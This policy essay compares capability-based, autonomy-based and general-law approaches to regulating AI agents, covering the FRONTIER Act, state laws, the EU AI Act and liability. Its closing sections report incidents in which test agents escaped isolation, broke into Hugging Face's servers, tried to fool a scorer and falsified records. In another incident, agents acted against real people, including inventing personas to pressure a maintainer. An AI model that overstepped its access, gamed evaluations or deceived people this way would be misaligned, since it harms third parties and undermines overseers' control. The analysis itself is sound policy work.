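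The licence requirement was a blunt form of capability regulation. The government worried about what the models could do once someone removed their safeguards, and on Mills's account the requirement applied to the models however people used them. A customer who only wanted a memo summarised lost access along with everyone running agents. A rule based on permissions would have let that customer keep access, but it would also have left dangerous answers available, since a person could have asked for exploit code in a chat window and used it himself.

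### Mandatory review before release

Rep. Gottheimer objected to the voluntary approach on the day of the order. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he called it a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth" and said developers must share models with dangerous capabilities before release. His American AI Security Act would make NSA review compulsory. He announced the bill on 18 September and formally introduced it with Lawler on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

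The Commerce Department would decide by regulation which "foundation models" the bill covers. Developers would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. They could generally deploy it only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but if the government failed to finish its review in time, they could go ahead. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but an overstretched NSA could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. Gottheimer wants the government to do the reviews because, he says, outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances.

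Nothing in MeriTalk's account makes a review depend on whether the developer plans to sell a chatbot or an agent. But developers would have to resubmit a model after "substantial modifications", which may or may not include giving it tools. The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase and defines it.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with Franklin and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes the bill as setting obligations "according to what a system can do". That is only partly right, because who has to comply depends on compute and money. The bill applies to "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties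 grow with the developer's size.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register, and regularly send the government a summary of risks from internal use |
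| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Capability matters in the safety framework, where a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk" and how it uses the result to decide on deployment and internal use. The developer chooses its own risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A smaller frontier developer doesn't have to write a framework. It must publish the results of any assessments made under one, so it could presumably comply by reporting that there were none.

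The billing company isn't in the table because it didn't train the model and so has no duties under the bill, however much its agent can access. OpenAI would have duties even for a research model it never sold, because the quarterly summaries and the verifier's work also cover internal use. This closes much of the gap left by rules that apply only once a company offers a product, and it is one of the bill's main strengths on national security.

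### Three routes to catastrophe

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to a single disastrous incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, and the model must have done one of three things:

- given assistance that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
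- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention";
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

An attack that shuts down a large city's water supply and causes $2 billion of damage could involve an AI model in different ways. A criminal could ask a model for attack code that he could not have found elsewhere, then use it himself. He could instead give an agent the goal and leave it to carry out the attack unsupervised. Or the model could break out of its developer's test environment and into the utility's network. The model answers a query in the first case, acts for the criminal in the second and escapes its developer's control in the third. A large developer has to assess all of these risks for the same model, because the bill distinguishes them only in its definition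 of harm, not in its rules for which models are covered.

The vague word "meaningful" matters less under this arrangement than it would in a rule that applied only to autonomous systems. Suppose the criminal approves all 300 of the agent's commands without reading them. A lawyer could dispute whether that is meaningful oversight, but the developer must assess the model either way. The attack may also count under the first route if the model supplied attack code that was not publicly available.

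The bill mostly ignores autonomy, but autonomy still changes the legal result for extortion and theft. If an unattended agent stole $1 billion by fraud, that would count as a catastrophe under the second route. If a person used the same model's answers to commit the same fraud and made each decision himself, it probably wouldn't, because the first route covers only weapons. The sponsors may have thought that ordinary criminal law deals well enough with human thieves.

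The bill's separate definition of critical safety incidents includes theft of a model's weights, "loss of control", and deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in probably caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI's duty to report it would have depended largely on whether it was a loss of control, which the bill doesn't define.

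### Whether adding tools is a substantial modification

Suppose a developer releases a model in March as a chat service, with a published risk assessment. In June it gives the model a web browser and a terminal. The weights haven't changed, but the model can now do in minutes what its users had to do by hand. Under the bill, the developer would have to publish a new report if this is a "substantial modification". The bill defines that as a significant change in how a model is deployed that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. It lists "adding a new feature" as an example.

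A terminal is surely a feature, and it makes an unattended cyberattack, one of the three routes, much easier, so the better reading is that adding one to a strong model would often qualify. But the definition is partly circular, because a change counts only if it calls for a fresh assessment, and the bill doesn't specify when a change calls for one. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria. Large developers would make the first decision themselves, and their frameworks would have to describe how they make it.

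If a customer such as the billing company puts a scaffold around the model instead, the developer does not have to file a new report, because its own deployment has not changed. This resembles the loophole from the start of this section, but the bill's definitions narrow it. "Deploy" includes making a model available for combination with other software, and catastrophic risk includes whatever is foreseeable from deployment. Any developer can foresee that customers will build agents, so its original assessment should have considered what the model could do in a good scaffold, even if the developer planned to sell only answers.

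Regulators would have to resolve an inconsistency in how the bill uses "substantial modification". The definition of a frontier model adds together the compute for original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification", where the phrase seems to mean further training. But the bill defines the phrase in terms of changes in deployment. A separate provision lets the Under Secretary demand an extra assessment after a substantial modification to a very large developer's "model, system, or operations". That wording is broad enough to include a new scaffold, and it comes closer than most of the bill to treating the whole system as the source of risk.

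### Audits and emergency orders

Under the bill, an outside auditor checks each year whether a large developer followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. For very large developers, a licensed "independent verification organization" also judges whether the framework is good enough. The standard is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This sets no upper limit on capability, and it could allow a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one.

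Verifiers would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If a verifier found that new capabilities had invalidated its earlier conclusion, it would have seven days to report this. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The developer would choose and hire its verifier, which is an obvious source of pressure. The verifier would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

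The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Orders would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models that rely substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not evade an order by slightly fine-tuning the model.

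An order can be limited to particular users, purposes or "channels of access", and can depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. The Secretary could therefore forbid a developer from offering a model with a terminal while still allowing its chat service, or allow agents only in isolated environments. A government with this power could have restricted Anthropic's models without causing a worldwide shutdown. The Secretary's power to restrict a model would depend on compute, but the restriction itself could still be based on autonomy or permissions.

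Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could challenge in court any attempt to use another power for that purpose. A letter like the one to Anthropic might then be unenforceable unless the government could show that it was based on a different concern, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

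Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI with little human work. If those duties survive, one form of autonomous work would be regulated in its own right.

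### The state laws

The FRONTIER Act borrows much of its design from the states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. CSIS found that all the US state bills it compared cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and serious crimes committed with minimal human control, and that most also cover loss of control. Like the federal bill, they define harm partly by whether a system acts without much human control. They set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Mills.

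The laws differ most on third-party evaluation of models. Illinois requires it, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used it. Legislators in both of those states considered a requirement but dropped the idea. None of these laws has the full-shutdown provision that helped make California's failed SB 1047 controversial, so the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would go further than current state law.

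Companies have generally preferred less regulation. CSIS also examined the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, which Anthropic proposed to legislators. It would apply only to the largest developers and systems, and it focuses on disclosing safety practices. CSIS was surprised that it contained no measures for protecting model weights. This is a serious omission for a rule based on capability, because anyone who steals the weights gets the capability without the developer's safeguards.

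The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers to address catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets. States could still regulate how deployers and users employ AI systems, so a state could require the billing company to approve each release by its agent, as long as the state placed no new duty on the developer. Trahan's rewrite would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

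### Training compute as a measure

Osogami's objection to compute thresholds applies directly to the FRONTIER Act. If an agent's ability depends partly on how much it computes while working, its training compute will not show how capable it is. The bill partly addresses this by counting later training, including the reinforcement learning that has done most to improve recent agents. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, and then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning to make it a better agent, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the bill covers the model.

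Computation during use does not count toward the bill's threshold. A company could take a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, let it search through thousands of possible plans for each task, and remain outside the bill. If the company then trained the model on the best of those plans, only that extra training would clearly count, although the search might have used far more computation.

Supporters can reply that the compute threshold only decides which developers have to assess their models for danger. It doesn't have to predict how well a model will perform as an agent, because the assessment should show that. Developers also know roughly how much compute a large training run will take before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. This is a good answer as long as the most dangerous models are also among the largest.

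The bill makes it hard to adjust if that changes. The Under Secretary may raise the compute threshold but may not lower it, and the expenditure thresholds can also only rise. She must still set the compute threshold at the level that best captures models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a future method needed only a tenth as much, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could match one that today takes 2 × 10²⁶, and she would have no power to include it.

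The sponsors would allow only increases in the threshold because, as computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies will pass 10²⁶ with models that are no longer remarkable, and the sponsors don't want to regulate all of them. But the same progress can make small models dangerous, and a law aimed at catastrophe should account for both changes. The EU has a lower threshold and, as CSIS notes, can directly designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. The executive order avoids the problem by testing capability itself, but the public cannot see its threshold. Congress could combine the two approaches by keeping compute as the ordinary trigger and letting officials add a smaller model that does badly on a published test. The test would have to measure how the model performs as an agent.

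## The case for applying general law to uses and harms

People who favor general law would decide which rules apply by asking what someone used the AI for and whom it harmed, not by measuring a model's capability or listing an agent's permissions. If a bank turns down a loan applicant because of her ethnicity, she has the same complaint whether a clerk followed a chatbot's advice or an agent rejected her itself. Discrimination law covers both cases, and the bank can't avoid it by redesigning its software.

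The best argument for applying general law is that technical categories go out of date quickly. If a law defined agents by the loop, the scaffold or the tool call, developers could build a product that does the same work without the named part. Fraud law has lasted for centuries partly because it defines fraud by the deception and the loss rather than the equipment used. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, calling the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He thought people could already bring civil claims over AI under state tort law, which compensates injured people even when they have no contract with whoever harmed them.

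Courts and regulators have so far been unwilling to let organisations blame their software. Dickinson Wright recounts how a tribunal in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer. Reed and colleagues describe a more serious case in the Netherlands, where the tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority said that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator replied that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. Neither case involved an agent that runs in a loop, but it is hard to see why using one would have changed the result.

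Some scholars think tort law needs only small changes. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. He would treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect. He also compares the difficulty of proving what caused an AI error to problems courts already handle in medical malpractice cases.

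General laws can also contain hidden assumptions about technology. Britain's Online Safety Act covers content that users generate on, upload to or share through a service. Reed and colleagues ask whether this includes posts by an agent that a company has told only to promote its business. The Act had already proved narrower than it looked when Ofcom, the UK regulator, investigated illegal AI-generated images on X. Ofcom could examine how the platform handled the risk of users seeing the images, but not how the standalone Grok service made them. Christoph Busch, another scholar in The Regulatory Review's survey, finds a similar problem in EU consumer law, which requires sellers to disclose information on the assumption that a person will read it before buying.

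### How the EU AI Act treats agents

The EU's AI Act applies specifically to AI, but it is neutral between designs. Its definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), covers both chatbots and agents because it includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy". Under the definition, a system infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and it may adapt after deployment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says that legislators deliberately avoided a category for agents so that they would not have to revise the definition whenever AI architectures changed.

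The duties on a system depend mostly on its use. Nannini and colleagues reduce this to the field an agent works in, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. Suppose the billing company buys a system that only ranks job applicants, and a manager decides whom to interview. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the provider must meet requirements such as risk management, logging and human oversight. The billing agent releases code while everyone is asleep, but it is probably not high-risk, because the Act doesn't list repairing billing software. Data-protection law applies if the agent handles customer records, and the Cyber Resilience Act may apply if its code goes into a product sold to others.

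This order reverses the one that permission tiers would produce. It makes sense if the main concern is an applicant who loses a job without knowing why. It is less convincing for national security, where an agent's access to a live network may matter more than the task its owner bought it for. The list does include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, so a provider of an agent for that work would have extra duties. But those duties depend on the purpose the provider intends, so they would not cover an agent sold for some other purpose and then used to attack a waterworks.

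The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the preliminary view that the Act's existing categories cover agents, and sets out the duties that follow. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities may require a developer to build safeguards into an agent. Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that deal with people or generate content. The requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The Commission says it will consider further strategies if necessary, and it has invited bids for technical help evaluating agents' safety and security.

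Nannini and colleagues agree that the Act covers agents but think many providers will struggle to comply. An agent with a memory can change its behaviour as it works, even if nobody retrains the model. The Act distinguishes between changes the provider planned for and a "substantial modification", after which a high-risk system needs a new assessment. If nobody can trace how an agent has changed, the provider can't tell which kind of change it was. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, the Act effectively bars agents with such drift from hiring, credit scoring and other sensitive uses, even though it is neutral between designs.

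They also advise providers to start with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, and to limit its access through controls outside the model. Supporters of permission tiers would recommend much the same. Under the Act, however, the inventory shows which existing duties apply, whereas under a tiered scheme it would determine what the duties are.

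The Act's critics doubt that its list of uses will age well either. Reed and colleagues argue that it imposes rigid processes on some deployments that don't need them and misses risks that nobody foresaw in 2024. They add that a regulator can easily check whether a company completed a document or ran a test, but that these requirements improve safety only if legislators chose the right ones. Their criticism weakens the claim that laws based on uses don't become outdated. Fraud and negligence law largely avoid this problem because they don't rely on lists.

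### Where autonomy comes back in

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, and its rules for them do take autonomy into account. Article 51 lets the Commission designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, based on criteria listed in Annex XIII. Point (e), which covers tests of the model's capabilities, includes its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. Since tools belong to the system, the Commission judges a model partly by the scaffolds that its provider supplies or that others can be expected to build.

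Once a model is classified as posing systemic risks, its provider must assess and reduce those risks. Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists factors for providers to consider: whether the model can operate autonomously and plan over long periods, its access to tools, the level of human oversight, and its interactions with other AI systems. The suggested safeguards include technology to make the environment in which AI agents operate safer, such as ways to identify agents.

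None of this creates a separate regime for agents. A provider that sells only a chat service has to consider autonomous use if its model poses systemic risk, much as a developer would have to under the FRONTIER Act. Nannini and colleagues explain that when the billing company builds an agent on someone else's model, the law treats the two separately. The model's provider is responsible for the model, and whoever supplies the finished agent is responsible for the system. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that OpenAI has already used the EU's incident-reporting requirement, after an agent incident involving a German wiki.

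### The national-security exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who carries out the activity. An intelligence service or a private contractor could therefore run an agent that breaks into foreign networks for national security purposes, without approval of any step, and have no obligations under the Act. National and international law still apply. The EU has left these uses to its member states because the EU treaties make national security their responsibility.

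The exclusion is narrower than its name might suggest because it depends on what a system is for. A commercial agent that endangers the power grid remains within the Act. If a defence ministry lends its system to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that use. The exclusion also applies to systems, so a company selling a general-purpose model on the EU market keeps its duties as a model provider even if some of its customers are armies. The largest gap is governments' own agents, some of which may have more dangerous permissions than any agent a company runs.

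Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. This could exempt much of the internal use that leads to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

### Liability when nobody meant to do it

General law can also make someone pay for harm. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that civil suits over autonomous agents would most likely rest on negligence. The injured party would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at a panel that lawyers will pursue the company rather than the model (Keith, *Panel*, 2026).

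Foreseeability is the difficult part. Suppose the billing agent needs a file from a supplier's server, so it logs in with an old password it found in the code and deletes some records in the process. The company, which never imagined this, may say that the harm was unforeseeable. The supplier will say that anyone who leaves an agent alone with passwords should expect it to use them. Each published incident strengthens the supplier's argument. OpenAI, for example, has acknowledged that its own agents used exposed credentials they found.

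Criminal law has a larger gap. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. An employee who used the old password deliberately might have committed a crime, but the agent isn't a person, and nobody at the company knew what it was doing. Ohm told the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit hacking law in such cases. If a person had asked a chatbot for the steps and carried them out, a prosecutor could examine that person's intent, so this is an exception to the claim that general law applies in the same way whatever a system's design.

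At least one lawsuit is already testing whether general law covers what AI systems do. According to Dickinson Wright, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws, arguing that the company can't escape liability by saying that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the suit, citing its published technical report and its decisions to slow development and hold back a model.

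Product liability avoids some of these questions because it depends on the product rather than anyone's state of mind. An EU directive that takes effect in December 2026 makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, would classify AI systems as products, as the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* explains. The bill makes no exception for systems that only answer questions. A claimant alleging a defective design would have to prove that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, according to the text on congress.wiki. For the billing agent, a claimant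 might propose a design that asks before using any password its owner hasn't supplied.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley took a narrower approach after the break-ins of 2026. On 1 October, he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The mental state required for liability would differ between the two groups.

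MeriTalk reports that the bill would cover an operator who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss through hacking. Recklessness normally means that a person was aware of a serious risk and took it anyway. Applying this to an agent is odd, so a court would probably have to ask whether the operator was reckless. Hawley's own summary in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* suggests this reading, since he says that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way".

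A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent was capable of hacking and the developer failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. "Had reason to know" is a lower standard, because a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at the company actually knew. This standard is easier to justify for a civil claim than for a prison sentence, and Murphy has said that the heads of large AI companies could face prison. Participants in the panel Keith describes warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent simply because its agent broke the law.

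In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and operator. It was testing its agents' cyber abilities, so it could hardly deny having reason to know that they might hack. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. For the billing company, which only operates its agent, the question would be whether someone recognised the danger of leaving passwords within the agent's reach and ignored it.

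The bill belongs with general law because it starts from a harm, hacking, that is already illegal. But it applies to agents, and it judges developers partly by what those agents can do. Congress would write a special rule for autonomous operation because the ordinary rule requires a person who had the necessary intent.

### Developer, deployer and user

An injured person also needs to know whom to sue. *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, from the think tank interface, sorts agents into five levels and proposes that responsibility should move towards developers as autonomy rises. At the lowest levels, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision and the user remains mostly liable. At the fourth and fifth, the user has less and less control, so more of the liability goes to the companies that built the model and the scaffold. Those companies may be held jointly responsible so that the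 victim doesn't have to work out which one made the mistake. Strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution, might suit the fifth level, where an agent has very open access and few people have a chance to intervene. Other scholars dispute whether levels are workable as a legal concept.

Under the British law on self-driving vehicles that inspired the scale, the person inside a car that is driving itself is not legally responsible for how it drives. The insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or software company. Interface admits that the comparison is limited, because Britain authorises such vehicles before they use the roads and there is no equivalent approval for agents. When interface published its proposal in 2025, the vehicles were not yet on British roads, so nobody knew whether the liability rules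 worked.

Unlike a passenger in a car, the user of an agent can also give it new abilities. The billing company chose to give its agent release credentials and to let it work overnight. If more autonomy always meant less liability for the user, the company could reduce its liability by supervising the agent less. Interface recognises this moral hazard and says that neither side should be "fully off the hook". It would expect users to take care in choosing an agent and deciding where to deploy it.

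Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible even when the agent is highly autonomous, because the user controls the setting in which it acts. The developer and the deployer, who adapts the model to a particular purpose, would share responsibility according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In the billing example, the supplier would first claim against the billing company. If the developer knew that its model tended to try any password it found and didn't disclose it, the developer would share the blame. So would the deployer if it had removed a confirmation step to make the product faster. For most cases, this is a better starting point than interface's, since the user often chooses how autonomous the agent is. Interface's approach is stronger where a consumer buys a finished agent and can't change how it works.

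Either scheme requires companies along the chain to share information. Confidentiality often prevents this, and some risks arise only when several companies' choices combine. Companies can try to solve the problem by contract, but those with more bargaining power may use contracts to shift the blame. Dickinson Wright describes a large provider whose updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Reed and colleagues point to UK financial regulation, which requires firms to obtain information and access from the companies they outsource work to. Suppliers responded by offering suitable terms, so the rule affected them indirectly.

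Reed and colleagues also suggest judging an agent by whether it performed at least as well as a person would have in the same situation. Courts could hear evidence from people who do the job. In the billing example, the engineer noticed that the fix would lock out the accounts department, so an agent that released it anyway would probably fail this test. The test is harder to apply when an agent does something that no employee would attempt, such as sending thousands of requests to strangers' servers in a minute.

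### Waiting for the catastrophe

Liability applies only after harm occurs, which may be too late for the worst harms. People killed in an attack can't receive compensation, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could spend $500 million on a safeguard that removes a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The safeguard would save society $1 billion on average. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so the safeguard would save it only $100 million on average, which is less than the safeguard costs.

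A lawsuit also requires someone to find out who was responsible. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that its own agents had breached Hugging Face. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators learn much from reviewing failures afterwards, since the same agent may act differently next time. They add that liability can discourage companies from monitoring closely, because doing so produces evidence against them. They would move towards monitoring agents as they work, with the power to suspend them.

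Supporters of liability reply that it changes developers' behaviour before harm occurs. Hawley told the hearing that developers who expected to pay for their agents' actions would take more care in training them. This is plausible for harms that happen often enough to be expensive, and the measures that prevent small break-ins may also prevent a large one. Officials can sometimes also go to court before any damage is done. The Hawley-Murphy bill would let federal and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers that attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences. Florida's attorney general has already asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. But officials need to know about a danger early to seek such orders, which usually requires reports and tests that liability law doesn't provide.

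Porcaro would go further and treat advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, like blasting with dynamite. Existing US tort law imposes strict liability for such activities because care can't remove all the danger. He argues that this would spare juries from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a fast-moving field. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Strict liability would make claims easier to win, but it wouldn't help with the $1 trillion disaster because the company still couldn't pay the damages.

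Compulsory insurance addresses that problem more directly. Keith's panel discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents, which requires plant operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. Under a similar scheme, AI developers would pay for some of the risk through premiums every year, even without an accident. But the nuclear law also caps the industry's total liability, so the public would still bear the cost of the largest disasters. Insurers would also want to know what a model can do and what an agent can reach before setting a price, so somebody would still have to measure both.

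## Whether autonomy changes the national-security risk

The three positions rest on different assumptions about where the danger comes from. Separate rules for agents make sense if it comes mostly from letting a system act unattended, but they would add little if the same model would be about as dangerous in a chat window. Until recently, people argued about this mostly from imagined cases. There are now real incidents and large tests, though nearly all concern hacking.

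Autonomy could add to the risk in four ways:

- Nobody stops a bad step before it takes effect, as when the billing agent released its faulty fix.
- Attacks run faster and at larger scale, because no person has to type each command.
- Attackers need less skill, because the agent does the parts they couldn't do themselves.
- The system exceeds its task and harms someone, although nobody intended it.

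A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. Requiring a person's approval might have prevented the trouble in the billing company's accounts department, but it won't stop a spy from using an agent to break in, because the spy is the one who gives the approval.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without the internet. Many of them found ways to exchange messages and get online, and on 11 July some broke into Hugging Face's servers.

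*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' records. About 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

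The agents went into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how their work on ExploitGym would be scored. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on every task, according to Greenblatt (2026). But some had read online that the scorer might also check how they obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool that check, and searched Hugging Face for information about it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

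The agents' attack on another company is good evidence that a system can exceed its task without anyone intending harm. Nobody told the agents to attack, and they often acknowledged in their written reasoning while working that the attack was out of scope. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A few refused, and OpenAI quotes some that called the hacking unethical in their reasoning.

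The incident also shows what can happen when nobody is there to stop a bad step. One agent paused after writing that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. An engineer reading along would presumably have said no. But OpenAI had not run its usual monitors on this test, and no alert led it to the agents until 19 July.

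OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable, because the company has since used the incident to improve its monitors. But if it is roughly right, software that watches agents and alerts a person when something looks wrong could replace much of the step-by-step approval that people find tedious.

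The number of agents also mattered. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that single agents of similar ability probably could not have. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Seven hundred people using chatbots could in principle have cooperated in the same way, but someone would have had to recruit them.

These numbers are estimates. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. At least 96 transcripts also contained small falsified entries that the attacking agents had made while practising how to deceive the scorer. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the investigators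 did not examine whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern.

### How often agents exceed their task

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that month and provides a better count. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet against real people and organisations.

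Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so the rate should be interpreted cautiously. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

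Someone who had no part in the test stopped the worst step. AISI's own security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance separated failure from success.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped. AISI had also switched off the classifiers, which are filters that developers use to block help with hacking. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, therefore found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". He is right that the setup made such attacks more likely, and narrower internet access would probably have prevented them. This incident therefore supports limiting permissions better than the Hugging Face attack does, because there the agents obtained access that OpenAI had tried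 to deny them. Still, nobody had asked AISI's agents to deceive strangers. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules, but in others the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and misbehaved anyway.

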